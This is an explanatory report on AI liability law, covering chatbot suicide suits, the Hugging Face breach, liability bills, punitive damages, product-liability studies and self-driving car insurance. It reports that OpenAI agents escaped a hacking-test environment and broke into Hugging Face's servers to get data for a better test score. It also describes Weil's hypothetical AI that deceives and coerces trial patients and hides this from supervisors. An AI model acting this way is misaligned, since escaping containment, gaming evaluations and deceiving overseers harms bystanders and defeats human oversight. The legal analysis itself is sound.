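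The number of suits against OpenAI has kept growing. On November 6, 2025, lawyers filed seven in California on behalf of six adults and a 17-year-old. Four of the users had died by suicide, and the others alleged delusions or mental breakdowns. The lawyers claimed product liability and negligence, arguing that OpenAI had released its GPT-4o model too quickly and made it too agreeable. Tech Justice Law (2026), one of the groups behind the November suits, filed three more in San Francisco in October 2026, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. Another family sued that month, alleging that ChatGPT drew up a schedule for reducing the epilepsy medication that was keeping their daughter alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. No suit against OpenAI over a user's death has yet produced a reported verdict.

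Both companies changed their products while plaintiffs were suing them. Character.AI announced new protections for minors on the day Garcia sued. A year later it said it would ban users under 18 from "open-ended" conversations with its chatbots (Los Angeles Times, 2026). On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI admitted in a post that ChatGPT's safeguards could weaken in long conversations. It introduced parental controls about a month later.

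The timing suggests that the suits had some influence, but not how much, because the companies were under other pressure too. The Federal Trade Commission demanded information about chatbots and children from both companies in September 2025, and California enacted a law on companion chatbots the next month. Character.AI attributed its ban partly to press reports and questions from regulators. Meta also tightened its chatbots' rules for teenagers that fall, after Reuters reported that its internal guidelines had allowed romantic conversations with children. Internal documents in which managers weighed the cost of lawsuits would be stronger evidence, but settlements usually keep such documents private.

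Companies might hesitate to fix a product if the fix could help a plaintiff prove the old version was unsafe. For this reason, courts generally don't let plaintiffs use later repairs as evidence of negligence. California does not apply this rule to strict product liability claims, on the theory that a company selling to the mass market will make the repair anyway to avoid further suits.

### The Hugging Face breach

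Chatbot users have a relationship with the developer, but Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, was a bystander when OpenAI's agents broke into its servers in July 2026. The agents had escaped from an environment where OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. According to a later lawsuit, they were looking for data that would help them score better on the test. Keith Porcaro of Duke Law School cites a Reuters report that OpenAI took nearly a week to realize that it was responsible (*Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, 2026).

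If Hugging Face sued for negligence, it would have good evidence of carelessness, because OpenAI had allegedly run the tests without the filters it normally uses to stop dangerous hacking, and failed to notice the escape. Recovering damages would be harder. Hugging Face's main losses were probably staff time, investigation and repairs, which a court might treat as pure economic loss. Hugging Face could argue that the agents had damaged its servers or data, but courts disagree about when altered data counts as damaged property. A claim for trespass to its computers would face a similar test in California, where *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003) requires some harm to the computer system itself.

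Product liability law fits badly here because it covers goods a company sells or otherwise distributes, and OpenAI was testing a model on its own systems. Ramakrishnan gives this gap as one reason to prefer negligence law, which covers careless conduct before release.

Porcaro argues that courts should treat advanced AI as an ultrahazardous activity, like blasting with dynamite, and apply strict liability. Hugging Face would then not need to prove that OpenAI had been careless, and a jury would not have to assess its research methods. He concedes that judges have traditionally reserved this category for activities that threaten physical injury or property damage, so applying it to a data breach would extend it.

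A hacking statute avoids much of this difficulty. California's lets a computer's owner recover losses, including the cost of checking whether the intruder changed anything, from anyone who "knowingly" accesses the computer without permission. The dispute would then be about what OpenAI knew. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, prevents a developer from arguing in its defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously, but barring that defense would not establish that anyone at OpenAI knew of the break-in. The federal hacking statute also allows civil suits, but it expressly excludes claims for negligent software design.

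Hugging Face has not sued. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI to give $100 million in computing power for cyber defense. He told CNN that his company of about 200 people had neither the legal resources nor the will for a court fight (Novak, 2026, *Hugging Face Doesn't Want to Sue OpenAI. It Does Want $100 Million*). A lawsuit became less likely still when Nvidia, which sells OpenAI the chips it runs on, agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion (Le Monde Informatique, 2026, *Hugging Face défend l'IA open source après le départ de Jensen Huang*). If an insurer had paid for some of Hugging Face's losses, it could normally sue OpenAI in its place, but it would face the same legal obstacles. People whose private data the agents exposed could also sue, but federal courts require proof of a concrete injury, and a risk of future misuse is usually not enough to win damages.

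The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI on September 29, 2026. It wants a court order barring the company from knowingly gaining unauthorized access to computers, directly or through its agents. It is not seeking damages, according to *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026), which also cites a CNBC report that this appears to be the first public case seeking to hold a developer liable for its rogue systems. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

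LASST is suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a private plaintiff enforce other laws if it has itself lost money or property. LASST claims as its loss the dozens of hours its staff spent briefing regulators and the public about the breach. A 2023 California Supreme Court ruling supports that claim, accepting that a doctors' association could sue an insurer after diverting 200 to 250 hours of staff time. Time spent preparing the lawsuit does not count. LASST must also prove that OpenAI acted knowingly. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports its allegation that employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". Even if LASST wins, an order against "knowingly" hacking would leave OpenAI free to argue after the next breach that it had not acted knowingly, though a judge could punish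 a violation as contempt.

State attorneys general have an easier route, because they can enforce consumer protection laws without having suffered a loss. More than a dozen have asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the breach. The Florida Attorney General had already sued OpenAI in June 2026, under the state's unfair and deceptive practices law and common law. In September he asked the court to stop the company from developing models without independent oversight. Such an order would restrict development directly, while damages would affect it only through their cost. Courts are usually reluctant to block conduct over possible future harm, and attorneys interviewed for Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* urged caution about suing to prevent an AI catastrophe.

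### Bills that would change the rules

AB 316 is a modest change because a defendant can still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable, or blame somebody else. Two model bills from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, would go much further if a state adopted them.

The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* would define a frontier model as a product and its developer as the manufacturer, even if customers reach the model only through the internet. Courts would still apply the state's existing tests for defects, but they would have to consider how well the developer tested the model, what safeguards it used, and whether a person could realistically have stopped the harm. The developer would have to keep safety records for at least six years. If it could not produce them, the court could assume the records would have hurt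 its case. Deployers and distributors could share liability with the developer, but contracts could not shift the developer's liability onto them.

Some obstacles would remain under the bill, since a state statute cannot override the First Amendment or Section 230. The bill's ban on contract terms that set the forum for a lawsuit would probably fail against many arbitration clauses, because the Supreme Court has repeatedly held that federal arbitration law overrides such state rules. The bill also leaves some doubt about internal tests like OpenAI's, because a court might still require a sale or release even though the bill declares a model to be a product for all purposes of the state's product liability law.

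The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* would make developers strictly liable for catastrophes, so plaintiffs would not have to prove a defect. The threshold is 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, more than $1 billion in property damage or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure. The Hugging Face breach would not qualify. Deaths caused by one developer's models over any 12 months count together, so 100 separate suicides could qualify if plaintiffs proved that the developer's chatbots had caused them.

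Unlike the product bill, this bill would exempt deployers, cloud providers and universities, so victims would have to recover all their damages from the developer. A developer that released a model's weights, the numbers that let others run and modify it, would be liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes for five years after the release. This would be a severe risk for open-model developers, who cannot recall a model or monitor its use. The bill's supporters can reply that no one else has the money to compensate people hurt by such a model.

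Illinois's SB 3444 takes the opposite approach to disasters of similar size. It would shield a frontier developer from liability for 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage, if the developer did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and transparency reports. OpenAI supported the bill in the spring of 2026, and Anthropic opposed it. A developer that ignored its published protocol might count as reckless, but one that followed a weak protocol would probably be shielded from liability.

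Under both approaches, a developer's liability changes abruptly at the damage threshold. Under Illinois's SB 3444, a negligent developer could owe $900 million for an accident that did $900 million of damage and nothing for one that did $1.1 billion. Under the strict liability bill, only victims of the smaller accident would have to prove fault or a defect. The Illinois rule is worse for safety because a company that could afford to pay for a large accident would lose the incentive to prevent it.

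California's SB 813, which failed, would have let a private body licensed by the state, similar to an independent verification organisation, certify developers that met its standards. A certified developer could have used the certificate as a defense to claims for personal injury and property damage. This would have encouraged developers to submit to inspection, but it would also have made the certifier's judgment decisive in court. Under ordinary tort law, a company can offer its compliance with a safety standard as evidence of reasonable care, but the jury can still find it negligent. As a middle course, a state could let certification create a presumption of reasonable care that victims can rebut.

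### The European rule

The European Union has settled some of the questions that divide American courts. Its new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. It covers software, including AI, whether it runs on the customer's device or in the cloud, but exempts free open-source software developed outside a commercial activity. Victims must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not negligence, and a judge can order the company to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the judge can presume a defect or a causal link that the victim has shown to be likely. Companies cannot exclude this liability by contract.

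The directive compensates death, injury, medically recognized psychological harm, property damage and the loss of personal data files, but not pure economic loss. Only individuals can claim, so it would not have helped a company like Hugging Face. Its preamble excludes the content of digital files, such as e-books, an exclusion similar to the American rule about books. European courts will therefore have to decide whether harmful advice from a chatbot is a defect in software or merely bad information. A company can defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless a country removes that defense. The defense could matter a great deal for frontier models, because their failures often surprise their makers.

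### Punitive damages for near misses

None of these rules solves the problem that a developer cannot pay for the largest disasters. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) proposes charging developers for the risk of catastrophe when a smaller accident reveals it. In the paper's example, an AI system that recruits patients for a drug trial deceives and coerces people into joining, and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred patients each suffer $100,000 of harm. A jury also finds that deploying the system created a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe that would cost $1 trillion. The expected cost is $2 billion, so each patient would receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

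The developer would then have a reason to reduce the catastrophic risk, even though it could never pay for the catastrophe. But the calculation assumes that a dangerous deployment reliably leads to a lawsuit. If only one in ten dangerous deployments produced a near miss that plaintiffs could prove, the developer would pay an average of $200 million for creating $2 billion of risk. To restore the full incentive, a court would have to award $20 billion, an amount that could bankrupt many developers.

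Existing law would also block awards like this. Most states require proof of malice or recklessness for punitive damages. The Supreme Court has held that few punitive awards of more than nine times the compensatory damages will be constitutional, and Weil's would be 200 times the compensatory damages. In 1993 the Court did uphold $10 million in punitive damages on $19,000 of actual harm, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost its victim millions. But it ruled in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) that juries may not punish a company for injuries to people outside the lawsuit, and nearly all the victims of Weil's hypothetical catastrophe would be outside it. Weil thinks state courts or legislatures could reform the malice requirement, but they could not change the constitutional limits.

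A jury would also have to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened. Weil replies that regulators face the same problem and have to solve it earlier, before any failure has provided evidence about the system. That is a fair answer to people who prefer regulation, but a regulator can require a precaution without estimating the risk exactly. Under Weil's scheme, an error of 0.1 percentage points in the estimated probability would change the award by $1 billion.

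Weil's more serious concession is that a catastrophe may come without near misses first. If that is usually so, developers can ignore the threat of punitive damages. They might also learn to prevent the small accidents that lead to lawsuits without making a catastrophe much less likely. Punitive damages also require someone to sue for them. The Hugging Face breach is the kind of incident Weil has in mind, but the direct victim does not want to sue and LASST is not seeking damages, so no jury will consider punitive damages unless another plaintiff comes forward.

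### How much liability is enough?

Weil wants tort law to be the main way of governing AI. Developers know more than regulators about their own systems, and strict liability would reward them for finding new safety methods. If AI also brings benefits that developers cannot charge for, he would subsidize those benefits directly instead of letting companies impose risks on other people. He accepts that tort law cannot deal with some harms, such as political disinformation or the pressure one company's release puts on rivals to move faster.

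Weil was responding to an article by Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who see tort law as a way to fill gaps until regulation arrives. They argue that courts may adapt too slowly and that overconfident developers may ignore the risk of being sued. To address both problems, Weil proposes legislation that sets clear liability rules early and requires developers to carry insurance, so that a more cautious company, the insurer, has a say in their decisions.

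Supporters of shields worry that developers who cannot predict what a jury will call reasonable may delay useful models or spend money on paperwork that would look good in court. A shield tied to a clear standard reduces that uncertainty and can give developers a reason to accept outside inspection. But victims may go without compensation when the standard proves too weak, as early standards for a new technology often do.

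Ramakrishnan raises an objection that applies to negligence as well as strict liability. The threat of suits may discourage frontier developers from looking for risks or disclosing them, because investigating a danger creates documents that plaintiffs can later use. Society depends heavily on these companies to find the risks first. The Future of Life Institute's rule on missing records would punish developers for failing to keep test results, and its list of factors would count inadequate testing against them in court. Both would reduce the advantage of not looking for risks, but a company could still choose tests that were unlikely to find anything alarming. Ramakrishnan concludes that government or credibly neutral experts need the power to check, before an accident, that developers are investigating the risks properly.

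## Has product liability made other products safer?

American courts made it much easier to sue manufacturers in the 1960s and 1970s. Injured customers had usually needed to prove negligence, fraud or a broken promise, but under the new rules they often only had to prove that the product had a defect. The number of suits grew quickly, so economists could test whether more liability reduces accidents. They found little sign that it did in the industries they studied. There is some evidence that moderate liability encourages research, but heavy liability drove companies out of the market in several industries.

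### Cars and small planes

Shavell's theory predicts that liability makes firms more careful, but he doubts it adds much for many widely sold products. *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) reviewed the statistical research on cars, small aircraft and a childhood vaccine, and found no measurable safety gain for any of them.

A study by John Graham compared American road deaths between 1950 and 1988 with the growth of carmakers' liability and found no significant effect. Graham also examined five specific safety problems, including the fuel tank fires in the Ford Pinto, and found that manufacturers responded mainly to regulators and to the fear of losing customers. He judged that every improvement would have come eventually without lawsuits, though the suits probably brought some of them sooner.

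Small aircraft provide a clearer test because liability costs rose so fast. Manufacturers spent $24 million defending and paying claims in 1976 and $210 million in 1986. The rate of fatal accidents had been falling for decades, and its decline slowed after strict liability began. Buyers already had a strong reason to care about safety because they flew in the planes, and federal regulators set detailed rules on design and maintenance.

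Meanwhile, prices rose and annual sales fell from 17,811 planes in 1978 to 1,143 a decade later. Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, argue that this made flying more dangerous, because pilots kept using old planes or bought homebuilt ones. They estimate that the aging fleet raised the accident rate by 25% to 35% between 1981 and 2000. Liability's share of that increase depends on how much of the fall in sales it caused. Recession, high interest rates and a large stock of used planes probably also reduced sales.

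In 1994 Congress barred most suits against the manufacturer of a small plane once the plane was 18 years old. *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2012) used this cutoff to study the people who fly the planes. A manufacturer cannot redesign a plane it sold 18 years ago, so any change in accidents at that age should come from owners and pilots. In a blog post, *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (Marginal Revolution, 2013), Tabarrok reported that the probability of an accident fell 13.6% when manufacturers' liability ended, and that modest reductions in flying explained most of the fall.

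The result points to moral hazard among victims, who have less reason to avoid an accident if they can sue someone else for it. The same could be true of a business that lets an AI agent change its software without checking the changes, but not of a bystander whose computer the agent attacks. The study does not test whether liability makes manufacturers design safer planes, because its method deliberately excludes their response.

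### Childhood vaccines

Polinsky and Shavell's review discusses the childhood vaccine against diphtheria, pertussis and tetanus. The vaccine's manufacturers faced an average of two suits a year between 1978 and 1980, and 217 a year between 1985 and 1987. The economist Richard Manning found that the vaccine itself did not change. Its price rose twentyfold, and more than a million fewer preschool children received it. Litigation cost about $5 for every dollar that reached victims.

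Two of the three American manufacturers of the DTP vaccine left the market, according to the Supreme Court's account in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011). The third estimated its potential liability at 200 times its annual sales. In 1986 Congress created a no-fault compensation fund, now financed by a tax on each dose. Families apply to a special court and do not have to prove that anyone was careless or, for certain injuries that appear soon after vaccination, that the vaccine was the cause. They can reject the award and sue, but the law protects manufacturers from claims over unavoidable side effects if they made the vaccine properly and gave proper warnings. In *Bruesewitz*, the Court held that this rules out all claims of defective design.

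Vaccines are a poor guide to how liability affects most products. Goldberg and Zipursky (2010), in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*, point out that biology and federal approval rules leave vaccine makers few alternative designs. Later research also cast doubt on whether the vaccine had caused the lasting brain damage at issue in many of the suits, and if it had not, manufacturers could not have prevented that damage by changing the vaccine.

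The fund's tax is the same whichever company made the dose, so it gives a company no reason to be safer than its rivals. The pressure to be safe comes from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which has to approve each vaccine. A similar fund for AI accidents would compensate victims, but without a comparable regulator it would reward careful developers only if their contributions depended on their safety practices.

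### Research and new products

Liability might also affect safety by changing what companies invent. Viscusi and Moore (1993), in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, compared large manufacturers in the 1980s by how much they paid for liability insurance. Higher liability costs were associated with more spending on product research when those costs were low or moderate, and with less when they were very high. For a company with average liability costs, the effect was a 15% increase in research relative to its size. The study compares different companies instead of following the same ones over time, so part of the pattern may arise because firms with complicated products do more research and attract more lawsuits.

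Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, followed 45 leading makers of medical devices from 1995 to 2020. They matched each company's FDA applications with large groups of lawsuits consolidated in federal court. While the suits lasted, typically about seven years, a sued company was about 40% less likely to apply to sell a new device in the same narrow category as the device in the lawsuits. Its competitors in that category also cut back, by about half as much. Applications in other categories did not fall, and neither did patenting. Applications for new devices recovered by about the second year after the litigation ended.

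The devices that companies introduced during and after the suits appear to have been safer. They led to fewer reports of malfunctions, injuries and deaths, and a smaller share of the reports involved serious harm. Galasso and Luo had no data on how many patients used each device, so some of the decline may reflect lower use. But the sued companies also filed more patents that mentioned safety or preventing failures, and that evidence does not depend on use.

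New product introductions began to recover only after the suits ended, however long they lasted, which suggests that companies were waiting for them to finish. Courts usually bar plaintiffs from using later repairs to prove negligence, but this does not fully protect companies, because the rules differ between states and plaintiffs' lawyers can find other ways to use a redesign against them. An AI developer can usually change a model much faster than a device maker can win approval for a new implant. But if its lawyers advise against a visible fix while a suit is pending, liability could delay the improvement it is supposed to encourage.

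Between 1999 and 2019, the FDA let some manufacturers report problems to a database that it did not publish. Galasso and Luo found that public reports made litigation more likely, but the 5.8 million unpublished reports did not. If a state requires AI developers to report incidents, its decision about whether to publish the reports will therefore affect how often people sue the developers. Publishing them would strengthen deterrence, but it might also make developers less candid.

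The Cato Institute's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?* raises the concern that liability may discourage products that are safer overall but fail in unfamiliar ways, because courts find innovative products harder to judge than familiar ones. For example, a jury might find an AI developer liable when its system misses an obvious tumor, even if the system misses fewer tumors than doctors do.

### When lawsuits reach the supplier

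The closest parallel to a frontier developer is a company that supplied a material for medical implants. In the 1980s, a firm called Vitek was the leading American maker of artificial jaw joints. Surgeons began to see the implants break apart inside patients, and Vitek filed for bankruptcy in June 1990. Patients then sued DuPont, which had sold Vitek about five cents' worth of polymer for each implant. *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) reports that DuPont faced 651 lawsuits and won every one that went to trial, but that the litigation took ten years and cost the company more than $40 million.

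DuPont stopped selling materials to makers of permanent implants. Dow Chemical and Dow Corning did the same amid a separate wave of lawsuits over silicone breast implants. In one survey, about 60% of material suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers, mainly because they feared lawsuits. Many of the others wanted the implant maker to promise to cover their legal losses and to prove that it had enough insurance and other assets to do so.

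Galasso and Luo measured the effect by comparing patents for implants with patents for other medical devices. They excluded jaw and breast implants because the suits had directly affected demand for them. After 1990, implant patenting fell by 36% relative to the other devices. It also fell relative to implant patenting by foreign firms, which could buy from foreign suppliers more easily. This difference makes it less likely that patients had lost interest in implants. The suppliers' own patenting of polymers did not decline.

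A simple model in the paper explains why the damage fell on the customers. Suppose a material costs nothing to make, and the most that implant makers would pay for a unit, after their other costs, is spread evenly between zero and $1. Without liability, the supplier earns the most by charging 50 cents, and half of the implant makers buy. If each sale also brings an expected 40 cents of liability, the best price is 70 cents and only 30% buy. Once the expected liability reaches $1, no price is profitable and the supplier stops selling to implant makers. It keeps inventing as long as its sales to other industries cover the cost of the research.

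The developer of a base model is in a similar position when a small company builds a medical or legal product on it. If the product injures people and the small company goes bankrupt, the victims have a reason to sue the developer, which can pay. In *Garcia*, the judge let a claim go forward against Google as an alleged component supplier. The developer might earn a few thousand dollars from such a customer and face millions in legal costs, so it could ban medical uses or demand insurance that only large deployers can afford. Galasso and Luo mention AI and robotics as fields where the same thing could happen, because many of the firms that build on a common input are small and the harms are hard to predict.

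The comparison with DuPont has limits. DuPont sold the same polymer to many industries and could do little to make a jaw implant safer except refuse to sell. An AI developer can change how its model answers medical questions and, if customers reach the model through its servers, watch for misuse. Liability can therefore improve a developer's product in a way it could not improve DuPont's. Business customers also matter far more to frontier developers than implant makers did to chemical companies. Developers that let the public download their models are closer to DuPont's position, because they cannot control what others build.

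In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers of implant materials from liability if they took no part in designing or making the implant. Implant patenting recovered gradually, starting four to five years later. Galasso and Luo estimate that the lost devices had cost society at least $4.1 billion a year, though they do not subtract the injuries that riskier implants might have caused. A state could similarly exempt AI developers from liability for harm that comes only from a deployer's design, while keeping them liable for flaws in the model itself. The law would have to let developers out of such cases early, because the common law protected DuPont, a materials supplier, only after years of litigation.

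### What liability adds

Polinsky and Shavell accept that liability could make products safer if nothing else did, but they argue that customers and regulators often already push companies to do so. Tylenol's market share fell from 35% to 5% after seven people died from contaminated capsules in 1982, and sales of Odwalla juice fell 90% after an E. coli outbreak. Federal agencies also regulate cars, drugs and aircraft. Polinsky and Shavell therefore think courts should count only the safety that liability adds, and weigh it against what liability costs. Legal and administrative costs come to about a dollar for every dollar that victims receive. They conclude that for widely sold products, suits by customers are often not worth that cost.

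Goldberg and Zipursky reply that this would leave a woman burned by her toaster without a remedy, even if she could prove that the manufacturer had ignored the danger. They also think the evidence cannot support the conclusion. The studies of cars, planes and vaccines test whether accidents fell when courts moved from negligence to liability for defects. None measures how safe products would be if manufacturers faced no tort liability at all.

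Critics of Polinsky and Shavell also argue that the two demand statistical proof that liability improves safety, but not that markets or regulators do. Firestone's defective tires probably caused several hundred deaths over several years before the recall. Liability, markets and regulation also work together, because a lawsuit can uncover documents that reporters and regulators then use. In a 1983 interview study, executives at large firms said liability influenced design more than regulation or reputation did, although they often could not tell what the courts wanted them to change.

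Goldberg and Zipursky are right about what the studies measure, so the studies are a weak argument for abolishing liability. But many states face a narrower choice, because ordinary negligence law already covers AI developers and reformers want to add strict liability to it. The studies examined a similar change, and their results give little reason to expect a large safety gain in products like cars. The results do not settle the question for AI, because regulators and informed buyers were already protecting the users of those products.

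### Do the same conditions hold for AI?

Buyers can see some risks of AI. A software company soon notices if a coding model introduces bugs, and it can switch to a competitor. Polinsky and Shavell expect market pressure to work less well when harm is rare, delayed, hidden or hard to trace to the product. Parents cannot easily tell how a chatbot will treat a depressed teenager after months of conversation. Buyers learn even less from ordinary use about whether a model would help someone build a weapon, or whether its agents might escape during a test.

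Many potential victims are not buyers. Hugging Face did not need to be OpenAI's customer for the agents to break into its servers. Polinsky and Shavell limit their skepticism to suits by customers, and consider the case for liability stronger when a company injures strangers, such as fishermen who lose their catch to an oil spill. Their article therefore gives reason to doubt some chatbot suits by adult users, but it supports liability for catastrophes that mostly hurt strangers.

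Frontier developers also face much lighter regulation than the companies in these studies. A company has to satisfy a federal agency with specialist staff before it can sell a new aircraft or drug, while frontier AI laws like California's SB 53 rely mainly on published safety plans and incident reports. Regulation is stronger in some areas where people use AI, such as medical devices, so liability may add less there. A federal audit system like the one in the FRONTIER Act would narrow the gap, if Congress passed it and the auditors were good.

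The device study offers a guide to how far such oversight should protect a company from lawsuits. The *Riegel* ruling protected only devices that had passed the FDA's most demanding review, not those that had merely been shown to be equivalent to an existing device. Galasso and Luo found that suits against the fully reviewed devices then became less common, relative to other risky devices, and that the remaining suits were no longer associated with a fall in new products. Illinois's SB 3444 would shield AI developers without any comparable review.

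### Rare disasters

Researchers could study aircraft because the United States had more than 200,000 small planes, and enough of them crashed each year to reveal a 13.6% difference. AI catastrophes would be far too rare for this method. If ten developers each had a 1% chance of causing a disaster in any year, they would cause two on average over 20 years. If liability led all of them to halve that risk, they would cause one. But the chance of no disaster in those 20 years would be 13% without the improvement and 37% with it, so 20 years without a disaster would be weak evidence that liability had worked.

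The studies contain no evidence that preventing ordinary accidents also makes disasters less likely, so ordinary accidents are not a reliable guide to disasters. The manufacturers studied could also mostly pay for the injuries they caused, which happened one at a time. When claims threatened to exceed what a company could pay, as with Vitek, the company went bankrupt and plaintiffs looked for another defendant.

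Measuring precautions would be more practical. Economists could check whether developers that face more liability run more safety tests, delay risky releases or put more of their computing power into safety research. Even then, comparing states would not help much, because frontier developers usually release the same model nationwide. A strict law in California could change the model people use in Texas, leaving no unaffected group of users for comparison.

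## What do self-driving cars show about liability and safety?

Self-driving cars run on AI, and they crash often enough for researchers to compare their crash rates with those of human drivers. State rules make the companies that operate them prove they can pay for accidents. Their record therefore offers evidence about liability that frontier AI models cannot yet provide.

### Who pays for a crash

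Engineers grade driving automation on a scale from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 2, which includes Tesla's Autopilot, the car steers and brakes but the driver has to watch the road. A Level 3 car drives itself in some conditions and can prompt a person to take over. A Level 4 car doesn't need a person to take over as long as it stays within the area and conditions its maker designed it for. Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs Level 4 taxis with nobody at the wheel.

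When a person drives carelessly, that person's insurer usually pays, and the manufacturer is liable only if a defect contributed to the crash. The driver is still responsible at Level 2, so a victim who wants money from the manufacturer has to show that the car's design or warnings helped cause the driver's mistake. A Level 4 taxi has no driver to sue, so the victim claims against the company operating it. Waymo both develops the software and runs the taxis, so a claim against the deployer also reaches the developer. With general-purpose AI, the deployer and developer are often different companies, so a claim against one may not reach the other.

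The law professor Bryant Walker Smith (2017) expects manufacturers to pay a larger share of a smaller total cost of crashes. As a hypothetical example, suppose crashes cost $100 million a year and manufacturers pay $5 million of it, because drivers cause most crashes. If automation prevented 80% of the crashes and manufacturers paid for the rest, their bill would rise to $20 million, even though the total had fallen by $80 million. Marchant and Lindor (2012) warned that this added liability could hold back cars that are safer overall. Manufacturers could recover the money by charging more for the cars, if buyers accepted higher prices in exchange for needing less insurance of their own.

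### Proof of payment and permits

California passed its self-driving law in 2012, and the Eno Center for Transportation's *California Prepares Driverless Testing Regulations for the Next Wave of AVs* credits it with inspiring the laws of the next 19 states and Washington, D.C. A manufacturer that wants to test on public roads must show that it can pay $5 million in court judgments for injury, death or property damage. The California Code of Regulations' *Requirements for a Manufacturer's Testing Permit* accepts an insurance policy, a bond from a financial company that promises to pay if the manufacturer does not, or a certificate that the manufacturer can pay from its own funds.

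The rule helps the victims of ordinary crashes, but it gives companies little reason to be safer. The amount is $5 million whether a company tests five cars or 500. A company that relies on its own funds has no insurer checking its work, and a large company would have had to pay that much anyway. A state that copied the rule for AI developers would run into the same limits.

California checks safety through the permits that go with the proof of payment. Under rules its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) updated in April 2026, a maker of ordinary cars must complete 50,000 test miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before starting a commercial driverless service. Makers of heavy trucks need 500,000 miles at each stage. Companies must also submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that their vehicles do not pose an unreasonable risk. According to the California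 DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), they must report collisions, system failures, hard braking and miles traveled.

Lawyers at Covington, writing on Inside Global Tech, point out that the DMV decides for itself whether a safety case is good enough and can bring in outside experts to review it. A company also needs the DMV's approval again if it makes any of seven listed changes, such as operating on different days. Much of the crash reporting duplicates what federal regulators already require. The permits do not cover less automated systems such as Tesla's Autopilot, because the definitions in the California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) start at Level 3.

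### What the insurance claims show

The most direct evidence on liability comes from a 2024 study by Waymo and the reinsurance company Swiss Re. It counted the claims other people made against Waymo over 25.3 million driverless miles in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. Swiss Re estimated how many claims human drivers would have produced over the same distance, using its own insurance claims data adjusted by zip code. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) reports that Waymo had nine property damage claims, 88% fewer than the human benchmark, and two bodily injury claims, 92% fewer. The reductions were 86% and 90% when the benchmark included only newer cars with modern driver-assistance features.

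These percentages imply that human drivers would have produced about 75 property claims and 25 injury claims. With only two injury claims, Waymo might have been lucky, but even a true rate of seven claims over that distance would be more than 70% below the figure for human drivers.

The comparison has other weaknesses. Waymo chooses where and when its cars drive, while the people in the human benchmark drive wherever they need to go. Claims also take time to arrive, and some close without a payment. But human drivers often settle small accidents privately, so insurers miss some of their crashes and Waymo's advantage looks smaller than it is. Waymo supplied its own mileage, and its employees helped write the study. Both Waymo and Swiss Re, which hopes to do business in this market, gain from a finding that the cars are safe and insurable.

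Waymo's later figures cover many more miles but count crashes instead of claims. Waymo (2026) reported that its cars had 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers over 220 million miles to the end of March 2026, and 82% fewer with any reported injury. Its next update, for 270 million miles to the end of June, reported reductions of 95% and 82%. Both comparisons include crashes that were not Waymo's fault. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars travel only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. Deaths are still too rare for a reliable comparison, since human drivers at the national average would cause about three fatal crashes in 270 million miles.

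*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) points out that calculating crash rates requires mileage data, so outside researchers can make the same comparison only for companies that publish it.

Insurers face a harder task than researchers because they have to predict the next year's claims, sometimes in a city where the cars have never driven. The usual method blends a city's own record with the average of other cities. The weight on the city's own record is w/(w + K), where w is the miles driven there and K is larger when claims vary a lot by chance and cities differ little. If K were 30 million miles, a city with 10 million miles would get a weight of 25%. Using 648 Waymo crashes over about 116 million miles, Jang calculated weights of between 12% and 46% for the four cities, so in each one an insurer would rely more on the average of other cities than on the city's own record.

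Software updates make the problem worse, because each new release can change how every car in the fleet drives. Miles driven on an old version are weaker evidence about the current one, and each version drives few miles in any one city. Human drivers as a group change slowly, so an insurer can use several years of their claims.

This evidence shows that Waymo's software has fewer accidents than people do and that insurers can measure the difference, but it doesn't show that liability made Waymo safe. Waymo also had to satisfy regulators and persuade passengers to ride in a car with no driver. Cruise, another self-driving car company, faced the same California tort law in the same city and had a much worse record.

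### The verdict against Tesla

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he bent down to look for a phone he had dropped. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, who were both standing beside the SUV.

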